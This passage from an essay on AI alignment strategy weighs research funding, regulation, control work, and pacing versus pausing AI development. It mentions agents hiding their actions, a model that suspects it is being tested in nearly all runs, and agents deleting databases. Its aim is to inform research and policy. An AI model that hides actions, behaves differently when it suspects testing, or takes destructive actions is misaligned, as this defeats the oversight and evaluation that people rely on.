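This objection is stronger against founding an AI company than against studying alignment, and it applies to some alignment research more than the rest. Training methods that make an agent follow instructions more reliably have an obvious commercial use, while tests that catch an agent hiding its actions mostly give a company reasons to wait.

In the timing example, waiting five years to start research gives a 43% risk of being late. Starting now would carry the same risk only if the research raised the yearly chance of dangerous AI from 5% to about 9%. A few hundred outside researchers seem unlikely to have such a large effect, given how much the companies already spend on capability. Work inside the leading companies could come closer. Companies have every reason to pay for alignment research that helps sell products, so donors and governments can do more good by funding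 research that doesn't.

### Might security or law do more?

Kapoor and Narayanan put control ahead of alignment, and some people would do the same with security, resilience or law. Jones's calculation doesn't show which of these should come first, because it treats everything that lowers the risk as one kind of spending.

The choice is mostly about where the next dollar or researcher would do the most good, which can change from year to year. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability and only nine were about controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Much control research appears outside these conferences, and the count relied on an AI model reading titles and abstracts. Even so, a gap that wide suggests another control researcher might add more than another interpretability researcher.

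Laws can bind companies that would never adopt a safety method voluntarily. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, because each company has a strong incentive to race even if all of them would be better off going slower. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and also wants regulation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone isn't enough. One reason may be that a large enough catastrophe would leave no solvent company to sue and perhaps no working courts.

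Regulators need a way to measure risk. Amodei proposes that governments should be able to block a model that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this but expects bitter arguments over individual cases, because the science of risk assessment is still so poor. If a model fails 3% of its test runs but suspected a test in nearly all of them, a regulator can't tell whether to allow its release. Alignment research would produce better tests, so a strict law would increase the need for it.

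### Pacing or a pause

Almost everyone who sees near-term AI risk as a reason for alignment research now doubts that research alone will be enough. They disagree about how much time the research needs and how to get that time.

Amodei's answer is *pacing*, or limiting how fast AI capability grows. His plan starts with outside evaluators working within each company, followed by an agreement among democratic countries on common standards and speed limits, and finally an attempt to reach a deal with authoritarian governments.

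The measures announced so far would gain much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version of his waiting period for using new models in capability research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this and a 60-day version in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The 60-day rule delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day rule by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

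In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe option is to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been fairer than 50.

The AI Futures Project does not want anyone to build AI capable of ending humanity until people know with high confidence how to make it safe. Lifland writes that America should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China is determined to race regardless, he thinks America should resume, but only as fast as it must to stay ahead.

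Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, but his argument for slowing down is not an argument against pausing. If there is a lot to learn from today's models, researchers could keep studying them for a long time without new ones. A pause in 2023 would have left them with much more primitive models to study.

Much of the disagreement is about how long the research will take, as the timing example shows. If it takes six years, two extra years cut the chance of being late from 26% to 19%, while the four months from a 60-day rule cut it only to 25%. If it takes 20 years, the chance is 64%, and two extra years cut it only to 60%, while ten would cut it to 40%. Someone who expects alignment to take decades would therefore find Amodei's plan almost useless, while someone who expects it to take a few years could think a long pause is not worth its downsides.

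Nobody has a good estimate of how long solving alignment will take, since researchers can't yet say what a solution would look like. That uncertainty is a reason to prepare for a long slowdown in AI development, even while hoping for a short one, because a treaty would take years to negotiate. Ord, whose AGI timelines are fairly long, thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between America and China are both possible, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

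### How much research, and of what kind

People who expect superintelligence within a few years should want as much alignment research as competent people can do, focused on systems more capable than their supervisors. They should also want that research to reveal problems quickly. One of Resolution's stated goals is to find evidence of why alignment is hard, and a convincing demonstration that current methods will fail could do more than open letters to bring about a pause in AI development. MIRI thinks research matters mainly if someone first stops the AI race.

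Amodei's view supports a large research effort on current models, much of it inside the companies, where researchers can see how training changes behaviour. If he is right that careful work can make the risk very small, the most valuable research is whatever lets a company recognise when a model isn't ready.

On the view that AI is a normal technology, alignment is one layer of safety among many and deserves a moderate share of funding. More should go to control, to monitoring tools that ordinary firms can use, and to research that reduces uncertainty about whether misalignment could ever be catastrophic. Even if AI capability levels off, this work would be worth its cost because it would prevent accidents such as deleted databases.

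Someone who thinks that dangerous AI is decades away and will require a new kind of system has less reason to fund experiments on language models. Ord's advice from 2014 suits that view. Following it would mean funding training, basic theory and people who can change direction, and leaving most of the specific work until the new systems exist.

For people who mainly fear misuse, some alignment research is harmful, because a perfectly obedient system also obeys criminals. They have reason to support work on making AI systems refuse dangerous requests and tell honest users from dishonest ones, but they would probably put more into law, computer security and screening DNA orders. A donor who can't decide between these views can split the money, and both Ord and Cotton-Barratt recommend a mixture. Under nearly all of these views, it would be worth paying now for a reliable way to tell how an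 AI agent behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.
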